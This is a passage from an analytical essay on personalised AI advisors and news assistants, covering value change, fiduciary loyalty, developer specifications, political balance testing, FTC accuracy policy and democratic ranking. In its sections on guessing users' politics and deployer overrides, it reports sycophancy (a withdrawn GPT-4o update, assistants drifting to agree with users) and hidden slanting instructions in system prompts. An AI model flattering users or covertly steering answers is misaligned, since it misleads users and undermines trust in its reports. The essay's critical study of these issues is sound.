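An aspirational self is difficult to serve because it may be vague, unrealistic or contradictory, and it changes over time. An advisor can "drop anchor" and hold to the values the user started with, or "chase the horizon" and accept whatever the user now professes. Lang calls this choice the Anchoring Problem. An advisor that always holds to the old values ignores real changes of heart, while one that always accepts the new values goes along with every excuse.

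Suppose the shop owner reads the notice about the vote and replies, "I'm not someone who cares about local politics." The profile may have been wrong all along, or the shop owner may have changed. They may also still want to be an active neighbour but deny it because the meeting is tonight and they are tired. Lang suggests that if the user is sincere and understands themselves, "I never cared" points to an error in the profile and "I no longer care" points to a change, but a person making excuses could say either.

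Lang draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard's account of weakness of will to separate excuses from changes. Some desires conflict only because of circumstances. A visitor with one day in a town, for example, may have to choose between a hike and a concert, and can weigh one against the other. Other desires oppose each other directly. A vegetarian may believe that the pleasure of eating meat shouldn't count at all and still be tempted by it. Lang thinks the advisor should normally support the outlook the person endorses after deliberation.

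He makes this only a default because considered judgement can be worse than impulse. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. An advisor that followed Huck's considered judgement would have urged him to turn Jim in. This is a problem for any theory that treats considered preferences as the final authority, because reflection can repeat what a person's society has taught them.

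Lang's remedy is "co-reasoning", a continuing conversation in which the advisor and the user owe each other reasons. The advisor contributes patterns from its records, and the user contributes knowledge of their own experience and life outside the conversation. When the user disowns an aspiration, the advisor asks whether they ever held it, what they felt on hearing the advice, and what has changed. A large, sudden change with no obvious cause requires a better explanation than a small one with an obvious cause. The user has to justify only the claim that they now hold the new value, not the value itself. Guilt or a sense of self-betrayal counts as evidence of weakness of will, while feeling estranged from the old aim counts as evidence of real change. If the matter remains unclear, the advisor leaves its profiles as they are and waits.

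The advisor has no veto, and Lang describes its role as a middle ground between paternalism and docility. An assistant that selects news could follow this model by dropping council stories as soon as the user asks, while keeping a record of the aspiration they stated in a calmer moment and raising it again a month later. If the assistant kept sending the stories until the user gave an adequate explanation, it would be overruling them.

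Even under the milder arrangement, people have to prove something about their own minds to a machine with better records. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz raised this objection in a commentary, which Lang (2026) quotes and answers in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*. Queloz imagines an advisor telling its user that they felt differently on 132 earlier occasions and that today's view is an outlier. Lang agrees that this would be hard to resist, but thinks it should be hard to resist, just as it would be if 30 friends and relatives said the same or if the user found the pattern in their own diary.

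That is a good answer about what the user valued in the past, but a weaker one about what they value now. The user could have changed this morning despite the 132 occasions, and Lang himself holds that aspiring is partly a matter of deciding. The comparison with friends also assumes that the witnesses are independent, but an assistant that has chosen someone's reading for years has helped produce the behaviour in its records. Some of those occasions may therefore reflect its own selections.

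Queloz also worries that companies or states could use such advisors to dominate people. Lang replies that a properly built advisor would take in information only from its user, so outsiders would have little influence except through the theory of value change that developers must build in. He suggests disclosing that theory, for instance by labelling the product "Callardian". However, an assistant that selects news cannot be protected by limiting its input to its user, because it has to read what publishers, advertisers and campaigners write.

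Co-reasoning handles frozen values better than imitation does because it has a procedure for accepting change, but it may still keep a person within the range of their present aspirations. Lang replies that someone who wants to be a more attentive parent will be sent back to their family, and that someone who aspires to radical self-reliance may become insular because of that aspiration rather than the advisor. Queloz fears that personal advice turns political problems into private ones, and Lang similarly answers that an advisor that pushed civic concerns on a user who lacked them would no longer be personalised. On this theory, a shop owner with no civic aspirations would have no claim to hear about the vote as a civic matter.

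### Who corrects the preferences

A simpler proposal keeps the recommender system but has it try to predict which items a person will later be glad to have seen, rather than which will engage them immediately. A developer could collect the data for these predictions by asking users, some weeks later, which articles had been worth their time. Related proposals include tools that ask probing questions about a difficult decision, or that warn people before they do something they may seriously regret.

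This leaves the judgement to the user and requires no theory of the self. However, people can rate only what they saw. If the system never showed the shop owner the notice, no later survey would record that they missed it. Developers could reduce the problem by occasionally including items that the system ranks low, though this would make the feed a little worse by the system's own measure. They would also have to decide when to ask, because the shop owner might resent the notice that evening, be grateful for it after the vote, and have forgotten it by the following year.

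*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that every attempt to correct preferences involves a judgement about what a good human life involves. Economists and philosophers have proposed discarding choices made under conditions such as addiction, or asking what a person would choose with full information. But someone must decide which conditions disqualify a choice and what counts as full information, and the person's preferences can't settle either question.

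The same objection applies to considered preferences. "Adequate information" about the cycle lane might include accident figures, the shop's accounts, or interviews with shopkeepers on a street that already has one. The shop owner could reach different conclusions depending on which of these they read first. Whoever sets the conditions for reflection may partly determine its result, even if they are sincerely trying to learn what the user thinks.

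Edelman and colleagues conclude that developers should adopt an explicit theory of what values are. They warn that without one, an assistant that guesses at a user's "true" values may project arbitrary interpretations onto them. Written statements of values don't solve the problem, because after a long conversation it is hard to distinguish what a user believes from what the model suggested and the user accepted. The same difficulty applies to Gwern's questions and Lang's conversations.

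One of the approaches they favour represents values as what a person attends to when making a meaningful choice. If a user says they want to live healthily, the assistant asks what matters to them about health, and may learn that they care about enjoying physical activity rather than improving their test results. A record of the shop owner's values would replace "supports cycling" with considerations such as whether children can get to school safely and whether the shop can keep its staff. Much of the apparent conflict between the shop owner's values and interests came from describing those values with a slogan. An assistant working from the more detailed record would report both the safety case and the parking loss.

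Edelman and colleagues compare their theory to a grammar, which governs how people speak without dictating what they say. The comparison is only partly convincing, because one version of the theory requires a value to be part of living well and not merely a means to something else. The assistant would therefore filter out "acquiring wealth", and a person who grew up poor might reasonably object. Still, a stated filter is easier to challenge than one hidden in a model's parameters. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that work on these approaches is mostly theoretical so far.

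How paternalistic an assistant is also depends on what it does with its guess about the user's values. If it adds one line about the vote and the guess is wrong, the shop owner loses a few seconds. If it leaves out something they asked for because it thinks they would be better off without it, they lose an option and may not notice. An assistant that used its guess only to add items, and labelled each addition, would be far less paternalistic than one that also withheld items. But a feed has limited space, so too many additions would push out what the user requested.

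### Loyalty as a legal duty

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act with loyalty and care in another person's interest. The law imposes it on doctors, lawyers and trustees because their clients entrust them with power and cannot write a contract that covers everything they might do. Benthall and Shekman find the same conditions in many digital services. Few users read the terms they accept, and a system that maximises advertising clicks can learn to present its interface so that people consent without understanding the terms. A fiduciary would need the user's consent and would also have to design the system so that this consent was likely to be in the user's interest.

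In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) apply this idea to assistants such as Siri and Alexa. They call an AI system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones visible, and puts users' interests first. Users or auditors should be able to inspect the system's goals, and preferably users could adjust them. Disclosure alone would not be enough, because companies would either hide their conflicts in terms that nobody reads or announce them so often that people dismissed the notices without thinking.

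Aguirre and colleagues also want the developer's income to depend on whether people use the assistant, not on what it recommends. A company could charge a subscription or include the assistant in the price of a phone. They admit that the best loyal assistants might then go to people who can afford them. These payment models remove the reward for promoting a particular mattress, but a company that depends on subscription renewals still has a reason to make its assistant hard to leave.

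This approach handles paternalism well as long as the duty is mainly to avoid disloyalty. Aguirre and colleagues distinguish clear disloyalty, such as making a poor recommendation because it earns the developer a kickback, from cases in which the user's interests are uncertain. A court could penalise a company for ranking a sponsored mattress review above the council vote without deciding what the shop owner really wants. It would only have to establish that the payment affected the ranking.

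A positive duty to serve someone's best interests requires much more. Aguirre and colleagues ask how to measure those interests, which ones count, and what to do when they conflict, but they don't answer these questions. They suggest learning the user's values from revealed preferences and asking the user questions where needed. Benthall and Shekman explain that behaviour is a poor guide here, since people may want a fiduciary precisely because they are unable to act in their own best interest.

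A click on the celebrity feud instead of the council notice may reflect impatience or little interest in the notice, and an assistant can't tell which from such clicks, however many it records. Reinforcement learning, a method of training systems to maximise a reward, treats the value of an option as its immediate reward plus β times the value expected later, where β is a number between 0 and 1 that is lower for more impatient people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reading about the feud is worth 5 to the shop owner now and nothing later, while the notice is worth 2 now and 6 later. The notice is worth 2 + 6β in total, so they choose the feud if β is below 0.5. At a β of 0.4, the notice is worth only 4.4. A patient person with a β of 0.9 who would gain only 3 later from the notice also chooses the feud, because the notice is worth 4.7 to them. Both make the same click, but the impatient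 reader might thank an assistant for insisting on the notice, while the patient one just isn't very interested in it.

The law sometimes avoids this problem by using the standard of a reasonable person. For example, the prudent investor rule requires American trustees to manage money according to accepted portfolio theory, not each beneficiary's hunches. But people don't agree about what a person ought to read as broadly as investors agree about risk and return, so a similar legal standard for a reasonable reader would be paternalism by the state.

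Imitating a person might lock in their present values. Legal standards avoid this because they don't copy one person's values, but they can preserve the assumptions of an earlier period. Under a standard from 1830, trustees were supposed to prefer regular income to speculative gains, and the prudent investor rule replaced it only after portfolio theory was developed.

Fiduciary law also guards against paternalism by limiting the duty to a particular role. A financial adviser looks after a client's savings, not their marriage. Benthall and Shekman therefore tell designers to establish the context first and assess only the interests that belong to it. This works for an AI system that gives medical or investment advice, but a general assistant that handles someone's news, shopping and messages has no such boundary. The cycle lane, for example, concerns the shop owner as a trader, a resident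 and a citizen.

### Duties to users and to shareholders

The best-known legal proposal comes from Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, who wants to treat companies such as Facebook, Google and Twitter as "information fiduciaries". They would owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, much as doctors, lawyers and accountants do. A group of Democratic senators introduced a bill based on his proposal, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, appeared to endorse the idea in an interview, according to the Open Markets Institute's *“Information Fiduciaries” Idea Won't Fix Platform Monopolies*.

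Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, object that the directors of listed companies like these already owe fiduciary duties to shareholders, while most doctors and lawyers do not. If Facebook's users would be better off with less tracking and its shareholders with more, directors who owed loyalty to both would have to betray one group. A passage quoted in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, calls this an "untenable position" under the law of Delaware, the American state whose corporate law governs Facebook.

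Benthall and Shekman reply that duties to shareholders have never permitted directors to break the law. A company that illegally betrayed its users would risk fines and damage to its reputation, which would hurt shareholders too. Loyalty to users would be one more legal limit on how directors pursue profit. The Harvard forum's article adds that Khan and Pozen's criticisms, if accepted, would undermine regulatory techniques common in other industries, especially financial services.

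These replies show that the two duties can coexist in law, but they give less assurance about how companies would behave. Under a precise rule, such as a ban on paid placement in answers, directors know exactly what they must give up. A duty to serve users' "best interests" is open to interpretation, and directors under pressure from shareholders have reason to choose the reading that costs the company least. A company could sincerely argue that users benefit from a more entertaining feed, or from advertisements that match their tastes. The objection is therefore most serious for the broad version of the duty, which also makes it hard to determine what users really want.

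Khan and Pozen also worry that fiduciary language could make the public complacent about the size of these companies and about business models that depend on surveillance. Doctors, by contrast, do not usually make their living by selling access to their patients. Aguirre and colleagues accept a version of this criticism, and say their proposal differs from Balkin's because a loyal assistant requires a different business model.

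The European Union has combined the two kinds of rule in a narrower field. Under its Data Governance Act of 2022, services that pass personal data between individuals and companies must act in the individuals' best interests. As Benthall and Shekman describe it, the law also forbids these services to use the data for anything else, or to base their prices on how much a customer uses their other services. A duty of loyalty is easier to keep when the law also removes some of the main reasons for breaking it. For an assistant that selects news, equivalent limits would have to cover payments for placement and the use of personal conversations to sell advertising.

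## The case for standards set by the developer

Instructions and considered values differ from person to person, so an assistant that follows either will often give two people different accounts of the same event. A developer could instead write one standard of accuracy and balance, publish it, apply it to everyone, and let users depart from it only within limits. The shop owner who loves cycling and a neighbour who drives to work would then read the same account of the proposed cycle lane unless one of them asked for something else.

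A published standard lets outsiders check an assistant's behaviour. If the assistant plays down the loss of parking, a reader who knows the standard can call this a fault and complain. Outsiders can't tell a fault from personalisation when an assistant adapts to each user in ways nobody else can see. OpenAI makes a similar argument in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), describing a clear public target as a way for people to work out whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature. The argument is stronger for widely used assistants, because a slant that would affect one newspaper's readers could reach hundreds of millions of people through a single assistant.

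### What users and deployers can change

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public set of instructions for the company's models, with commentary for human readers. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI compares a good model to a human assistant of high integrity, who helps people make their own decisions and doesn't steer them with an agenda. Anthropic's comparable document for its assistant Claude, which it calls a constitution, covers honesty, manipulation and users' independent thinking.

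OpenAI gives each of its rules an authority level, which determines who can override it. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with higher authority.

| Kind of rule | Example | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | No help with making a bomb | Nothing a user or deployer writes |
| User-level default | Truthfulness and objectivity | An explicit instruction |
| Guideline-level default | Tone and style | An explicit instruction or cues in the conversation |

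Objectivity is therefore harder to change than tone but much easier to change than a safety rule. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an essay on an earlier edition, lists "Do not lie" at the same user level. Suppose the shop owner chats happily about bicycles and then asks how cycle lanes affect local trade. The assistant may match the cheerful tone, but it should not make the evidence sound better than it is. If the shop owner writes, "Give me only the case for the lane," the assistant can do so. OpenAI requires an explicit instruction so that the user knows the factual stance has shifted.

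This reasoning works only if the user gave the instruction. Deployers can also override defaults, usually in a system prompt that users never see. OpenAI has pledged not to use system prompts to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The pledge does not bind a car manufacturer that builds a travel assistant on the same model and tells it to dwell on the drawbacks of cycle lanes. It also does not bind OpenAI's competitors, as the hidden instructions in xAI's Grok showed.

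The *Model Spec* also covers only the model, and OpenAI notes that people use a system with other layers, including memory and custom instructions. This is a large gap for an information diet, because a product could show the shop owner nothing except celebrity news while the model summarised every item objectively. OpenAI partly fills the gap with a separate commitment, saying it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. Outsiders would need access to the company's training objectives to verify this.

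OpenAI does not want its models to enforce their own idea of a good society. It writes that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one for models to pursue on their own, because otherwise OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A user who asks for a business plan for a tobacco company should get one without first having to justify the venture. On this view, the developer's standard mostly determines what the model does when the user has expressed no preference. It therefore supplies the defaults that even a loyal assistant needs and that the case for obeying users left unspecified.

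Those defaults still come from a private company. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the *Model Spec*, and a group of staff from different departments approves the final version. The company collects public comments and has revised the text in response, but users have no vote. In Pettit's terms, the company is still the doorkeeper, though its rules are public. OpenAI argues that publishing the rules constrains change because any change has to be explicit. This is an advantage over secret rules, but only if someone notices the change and can act on it.

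### Personalisation within bounds

A single standard may also serve some people badly. In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) complain of a "tyranny of the crowdworker", in which feedback from typically fewer than 100 people, who follow guidelines from a few developers, shapes models that hundreds of millions use. They give the example of WebGPT, a system that put Western and American customs first when asked what a wedding looks like. Users can correct defaults that don't suit them, but that work falls mostly on minorities.

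A language model writes by repeatedly estimating the probability of the next word given the words so far. In a personalised model, the estimate also depends on the user, so two people can ask the same question about weddings or a cycle lane and receive different answers. Kirk and colleagues expect personalisation to make answers more useful and more respectful of different values, but also to reinforce biases, narrow the range of information people see and encourage profiling. They do not claim that users would endorse the results on reflection.

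Their solution lets users personalise within three tiers of limits, each set by a different party. Legislatures and courts set the top tier, which rules out illegal content such as incitement to genocide. In the second tier, each developer or developer community sets its own restrictions on lawful but contested behaviour. In the third, users decide the rest, such as how difficult the text should be and what the assistant should remember. A lower tier can't permit what a higher one forbids.

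Political information falls mostly in the middle tier, where the proposal gives companies wide discretion. Kirk and colleagues accept that one developer might let users align a model with the far left or the far right while another allowed only centrist positions, and that such choices may rest on ethics, strategy or profit. Competition among developers would give users some choice of rules. It would also weaken the case for a common standard, since two people who disagreed about the cycle lane could each pick a company whose assistant took their side.

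OpenAI, by contrast, reserves its hard rules mainly for serious harm and lets users change an answer's point of view if they ask. This leaves less to the company's political judgement, but much then depends on what counts as asking.

### Guessing a user's politics

The political scientist Andrew Hall illustrates this problem in *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* with a user who asks whether governments should restrict gender-affirming medical care for minors, reads a balanced summary, and then asks what they personally should think. The assistant might notice sympathy for transgender inclusion in the user's earlier conversations and make the best case against restrictions. The user would find the answer convincing without learning that several European countries have adopted more restrictive guidelines. Someone with the opposite history could get an equally convincing case for restrictions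 that left out the facts against them.

Hall objects that political intent is unstable. A person asking a political question may be undecided, angry or testing the assistant, and a system that infers what they want to hear will drift towards agreeing with them. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 for this kind of sycophancy. A wrong guess is hard to correct because the user doesn't know that the assistant has made one. Even a correct guess may do harm. Hall cites research suggesting that people prefer chatbots that share their politics, even though they end up less informed.

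Hall would have users declare a perspective instead. In a prototype he built, the user first gets a neutral answer and can then ask for another from a menu of political personas. Each persona is a different set of instructions to the same model, Google's Gemini. A company could also show two perspectives side by side or have users choose one in advance. Hall sees drawbacks in all three designs: few people may ask for a second view, side-by-side answers are tiresome to read, and users who choose in advance could forget their choice and remain in an echo chamber.

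A menu doesn't remove the developer's influence either, because someone has to decide which perspectives to include. One reader of Hall's post asked why the menu had no Greens or social democrats. Hall suggests that political groups could help to write the personas, or that outsiders could offer their own in a marketplace, which the company would then have to rank. The menu's advantage is that people can see when a party is missing, whereas they can't see when an assistant has misjudged them. Hall discloses consulting income from Meta, which develops AI models, though a proposal that makes assistants less convenient to use doesn't obviously favour such a company.

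His approach fits the *Model Spec* well, because choosing a persona is an explicit instruction. But both proposals start from a neutral answer, and many critics doubt that one exists.

### Testing for balance without a neutral baseline

Developers have no earlier, unbiased version of a model to return to, according to a joint comment to a government agency by Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three American non-profits that campaign on free expression and technology. Initial training teaches a model statistical patterns in language, but the result can behave strangely and is unsuitable for many practical tasks. The developer therefore trains it further to answer questions and take turns in a conversation, and at this stage people usually judge which answers are better. The groups also quote a paper by David Rozado and Philip Tetlock, who argue that even judges drawn from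 a broad cross-section of society would tend to reproduce the assumptions of their time.

Selection is even harder to make neutral. A single claim in an answer can be right or wrong, but the three groups compare asking whether a whole model is accurate to asking whether a search engine's algorithm is accurate. No fact determines which five of all the true statements about a cycle lane belong in a short answer.

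The objection rules out any claim to perfect neutrality, but some selections can still be more slanted than others. A tester can look for unequal treatment without knowing what a perfectly neutral answer would be. Suppose someone writes 200 pairs of requests for speeches that differ only in which side they take, such as one for the cycle lane and one against it, and the assistant adds a warning about weak evidence to 6% of the speeches in favour and 35% of the speeches against. That difference would need an explanation, whatever the right number of warnings is.

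Unequal treatment would sometimes have a good explanation. If the requests were about whether vaccines cause autism, treating both sides equally would be inaccurate. The tester therefore has to decide in advance which questions are open, and people disagree about that too. Paired tests work best on disputes about priorities, such as parking versus cycling, and worst where the two sides dispute the facts. They also cover only subjects the user has already raised. An assistant could write equally good speeches for both sides and still never tell the shop owner about the vote. To detect that, a tester would have to compare what the assistant brings up for different users over weeks.

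OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of their models' political balance in late 2025. A company that tests its own model chooses the questions and defines balance. If it also uses one of its models to grade the answers, the grader may miss biases it shares with the model being tested. Publishing the prompts and answers would let others regrade them with different judges.

OpenAI has since released a broader set of tests, Model Spec Evals, which uses a small number of scenarios to cover as many of the *Model Spec*'s rules as possible. OpenAI reports that newer models comply better. It believes that most of the improvement is genuine and that a small part comes from judging older models by rules written after their release. It also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document, because it aims to write rules up to about three months ahead of current behaviour and because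 training can teach the wrong lesson or miss unusual cases.

A small test can reveal a common fault but can easily miss rare ones. If a model passes all 20 test examples for a rule, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, because a model that fails 14% of the time would pass all 20 by luck about one time in 20. Passing 1,000 examples would lower that limit to about 0.3%. An assistant that gave ten million political answers a day, another invented figure, might still get 30,000 of them wrong, even if the test questions closely resembled real ones.

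Readers can also judge whether an answer is balanced. Hall reports that in research with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, Democrats preferred left-leaning answers to right-leaning ones and Republicans the reverse, but both groups liked neutral answers best. This weakens the suspicion that balance is just the developer's own politics, since people on opposite sides recognised and valued something similar. Approval from both parties is still an imperfect measure, because an answer could earn it by leaving out facts that either side dislikes.

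### Whether the state may set the standard

If companies can't be trusted to write and grade their own standards, a government might do it for them. The United States has begun to do this for the models it buys. Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which President Trump issued in July 2025, names several ideas as objectionable, including critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. Later guidance from his administration calls for models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. As Hall quotes the guidance, developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

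Hall reads the guidance as encouraging companies to infer what users want. The exception he quotes doesn't require inference, and a perspective the user declares would satisfy it more clearly than one guessed from their history. The exception is also close to OpenAI's rule that only an explicit instruction should change a model's factual stance. The order is less consistent with its own aim of neutrality, because it singles out ideas associated with one side. Even so, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF concede that the order may well be lawful for government purchases, since a government can generally choose which speech it adopts as its own.

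Regulating what private companies offer the public raises harder questions. In December 2025 Trump directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, to address state laws that require companies to alter truthful AI outputs. The FTC responded with its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, released on 1 July 2026. The agency relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business conduct. In earlier AI cases, it mostly pursued exaggerated claims about what a product could do, such as DoNotPay's advertising of a "robot lawyer".

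Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the FTC's proposed theory of deception. AI companies have told customers, openly or by implication, that their systems aim to give accurate, objective and useful answers, and customers reasonably believe them. A company therefore misleads its customers if it deliberately steers answers towards another goal without adequate disclosure, whether its motive is ideology, public pressure or fear of liability. Honest errors caused by the limits of the technology generally don't count as deception. A company can avoid the charge by disclosing its aims prominently enough to change what customers expect, but a line in the terms of service would not be enough.

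According to *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*, a summary by the law firm Spencer Fane, the agency shows that people rely on AI answers by citing data suggesting that they accept them without checking more than 90% of the time. The figure is evidence of trust, but it doesn't measure what people expect on contested questions. Someone can accept a conversion from miles to kilometres without checking it and still not assume that the assistant has no political slant. Spencer Fane adds that the draft policy allows for systems that balance accuracy against goals such as brevity, and for users who ask for inaccurate output, as in fiction.

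The theory also applies to a company that steers its system to obey a state law. The agency's main example is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, under which AI companies may be liable for discriminatory outcomes when their customers use their systems. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) claimed that the act appears to coerce companies into altering outputs to serve the state's ideological aims, and that federal law overrides such a law where the two conflict. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center disputes the premise that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. The center has a point about many ordinary cases, because if a system wrongly rates reliable borrowers from one group as risky, correcting the error makes it both fairer and more accurate.

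Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF object mainly on free speech grounds. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media platforms express themselves when they choose and arrange other people's posts. The three groups argue that training and instructing a model takes the same kind of editorial judgement, and that users have their own right to receive the results. They imagine the FTC telling newspapers that, because newspapers claim to report the truth, any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or carry a permanent disclaimer, a demand few people would call consumer protection.

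They also argue that the draft is politically one-sided. Its examples of suppressed accuracy include a developer that tries to correct "historical injustices" and a company that pursues "equity", both concerns of the left. A later commission with different politics could use the same power against a model's treatment of climate science or vaccines. Fukuyama has the same worry about platforms, whose power he compares to a loaded gun.

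The newspaper comparison is less convincing when a company has made a specific promise. If a developer advertises political neutrality and secretly instructs its assistant to favour one party, the FTC can compare the promise with the instruction without deciding which party is right. Mint's *‘Everyone should be deeply suspicious’* (2026) describes the proposal in roughly these narrower terms, as covering what companies promise about their chatbots and not every answer the chatbots give. The three groups accept that the FTC may police marketing claims and specific false statements that cause commercial harm. The disagreement is about implied promises, because if the FTC can infer a promise of objectivity from almost any assistant, it must then decide what objectivity requires.

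Proof would be difficult under either reading. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* points out that AI systems already give different answers to the same question and that the agency has no test for separating an honest mistake from deliberate steering. A leaked system prompt could settle a case. If a slant came from training, investigators could use paired tests to show that it exists, but they would still be left arguing about whether the developer intended it.

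The public comment period closed on 31 July 2026. By September the FTC had not adopted a final version or given a date for one. If it does adopt the draft, publishing a standard could become a legal risk for a developer, because the agency could more easily accuse a company of breaking its word if it had promised objectivity in detail than if it had promised little. The *Model Spec* would probably not count as sufficient disclosure, since few users will read it before asking about a cycle lane.

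## The claims of other people and of public debate

A user's instructions and a developer's rules mainly protect the person who reads the answer. But that person also votes, sits on juries, decides whether to vaccinate a child and argues with neighbours, so the assistant's selection of information also affects other people. An assistant could therefore harm others even if it serves its user perfectly and says nothing false.

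Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people live near the proposed cycle lane and all want a public hearing, which the council will hold if 50 of them sign a petition. Each has an assistant that serves only that person and shows the notice about the petition only if reading it is worth the user's time. One signature rarely decides anything, so the assistants show the notice to just 30 residents who follow council business closely, and the hearing never happens. Each assistant was right about its own user, because a 31st signature would have changed nothing. The residents needed to see the notice at the same time, but serving only one of them gave an assistant no reason to arrange that.

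Lazar and colleagues blame similar failures of collective action on systems that optimise each user's short-term engagement, and think most users would reject the results if asked beforehand. The petition example suggests that replacing clicks with considered interests isn't enough to solve the problem. Written preferences could solve part of it, since residents can ask to see anything that needs many neighbours to act together, but only if enough of them think to ask.

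Public debate also needs some shared facts. The shop owner who reads about accidents and the neighbour who reads about lost parking may both be well informed and still be unable to agree at a hearing on what the dispute is about. *For Personalized AI, How Agreeable Is Too Agreeable?* (Joshi, 2024) describes the extreme case as a "filter bubble of one", in which an assistant built to please never presents its user with a challenging idea. Joshi warns that small effects of this kind could add up across many users and erode the basis for a shared truth. This is a prediction. People never all read the same newspaper, but they could buy the rival paper to see what the other side was reading, which they can't do with a neighbour's assistant.

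People also have a claim to be heard by those who vote on their interests. If the shop owner's vote could take away a disabled neighbour's parking space, the neighbour can reasonably want the shop owner to hear the argument against the lane first. It is less certain that hearing opposing arguments makes people more tolerant. Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) note in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* that earlier research attributed polarisation to isolation among like-minded people, while more recent evidence points to repeated contact with outsiders, which can make local quarrels line up with national party divisions. The case for exposing people to opposing arguments is therefore stronger when it rests on fairness than when it rests on reducing hostility.

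### Writing societal values into a ranking

Bernstein, Christin and colleagues argued in *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms* (2023) that social media feeds already embed values, mostly the individual user's agency, enjoyment and stimulation. Platforms have occasionally tried to add others. Facebook experimented with demoting posts that users considered "bad for the world", but cancelled the change because people used Facebook less. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues wrote in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) that feeds still operated with little consideration for the values in the content they amplified.

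Bernstein and colleagues propose borrowing measures that social scientists have already tested. A developer picks a measure of the value in question, turns its questionnaire or rating guide into a prompt for a language model, compares the model's ratings with those of trained people, and then adds the ratings to the ranking formula. Jia and colleagues did this for anti-democratic attitudes, which political scientists measure with eight variables, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. GPT-4 rated political posts on each variable, and the researchers added up each post's ratings to get one score. The model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.75 with human ratings, where 1 would mean that both ranked the posts in the same order.

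Political science can help measure how anti-democratic a post is, but someone has to choose how much that score counts in the ranking. Suppose, as a simplification, that a feed ranks posts by E − wD, where E is predicted engagement, D is the anti-democratic score, and w is the weight the platform gives that score. An angry post that calls the lane's opponents thugs has an E of 0.30 and a D of 0.6, and a calm report of the council meeting has an E of 0.20 and a D of 0. The angry post ranks first if w is below one sixth, and the report does if w is higher.

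Measuring D takes judgement too. Bernstein and colleagues print a prompt that grades posts for partisan violence from 1 to 3. A post gets a 1 if it contains no support for violence, no partisan name-calling, and no emotion or exaggeration. It gets a 2 if it contains name-calling or emotion but no support for violence, and a 3 if it contains all of these. Under a literal reading of the prompt, a grieving parent's post about a cyclist's death gets a 2, while a post that calmly recommends violence fits none of the grades. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that anger may be an appropriate response to injustice, and recommend balancing several values instead of pursuing one.

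In the experiments, demoting high-scoring posts reduced hostility between American partisans by about a quarter of a standard deviation, roughly as much as showing posts in chronological order did. Much of the benefit may therefore come from dropping engagement as the objective, which a developer can do without a theory of democracy. But an assistant that writes a single answer can't use chronological order instead, so its developer must choose some other objective.

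Societal values also conflict with one another. When Facebook gave priority to conversations between friends, it also spread more misinformation. Bernstein and colleagues contrast the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argues that democracy flourishes when there are public spheres for debate, with Nancy Fraser, who argues that marginalised groups lack equal access to those spheres and must form their own. A ranking that broke up like-minded groups to serve Habermas's ideal could harm the groups Fraser wants to protect. Bernstein and colleagues suggest settling such conflicts through wider participation combined with a bill of rights. They also describe a platform offering a "prodemocratic feed" that users can choose to switch on.

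The people who turn on a setting to broaden their reading may be the ones who need it least. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) reports that designs with this aim have often worked only for people who were already open to other views.

Besides ranking posts, a personal assistant could help public debate by telling residents how many of their neighbours would join a petition, warning a user about an attempt at manipulation, or helping a tenants' group with no staff put its case to the council. Some writers on AI and democracy want agents built for these purposes but would still leave certain things to people. Residents who meet to discuss the cycle lane may change their minds about what they want, while a negotiation between their assistants would at best find a compromise among their old preferences. The losing side also has more reason to accept a decision if it can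 follow how it was reached, which is difficult if opaque models produced it. On this view, the assistant should get the shop owner to the meeting rather than attend in their place. These writers also consider repairs to courts, parliaments and the press more urgent than any technical remedy.

### Bubbles and echo chambers

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two ways a person can lose touch with other views. An epistemic bubble leaves out relevant voices, often unintentionally. People who get their news from friends, for example, miss whatever those friends don't follow. An echo chamber discredits outsiders. Its members trust one another strongly, distrust everyone else, and share beliefs that justify this difference in trust. Nguyen's main example comes from a study of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, whose attacks on the mainstream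 media gave his followers a reason to dismiss criticism before they heard it.

An assistant that adds one opposing article each morning might help someone in a bubble, who has missed such articles but has no particular reason to distrust them. Someone in an echo chamber may see the same article as another of the lies that insiders predicted, so it can strengthen the belief it was meant to correct.

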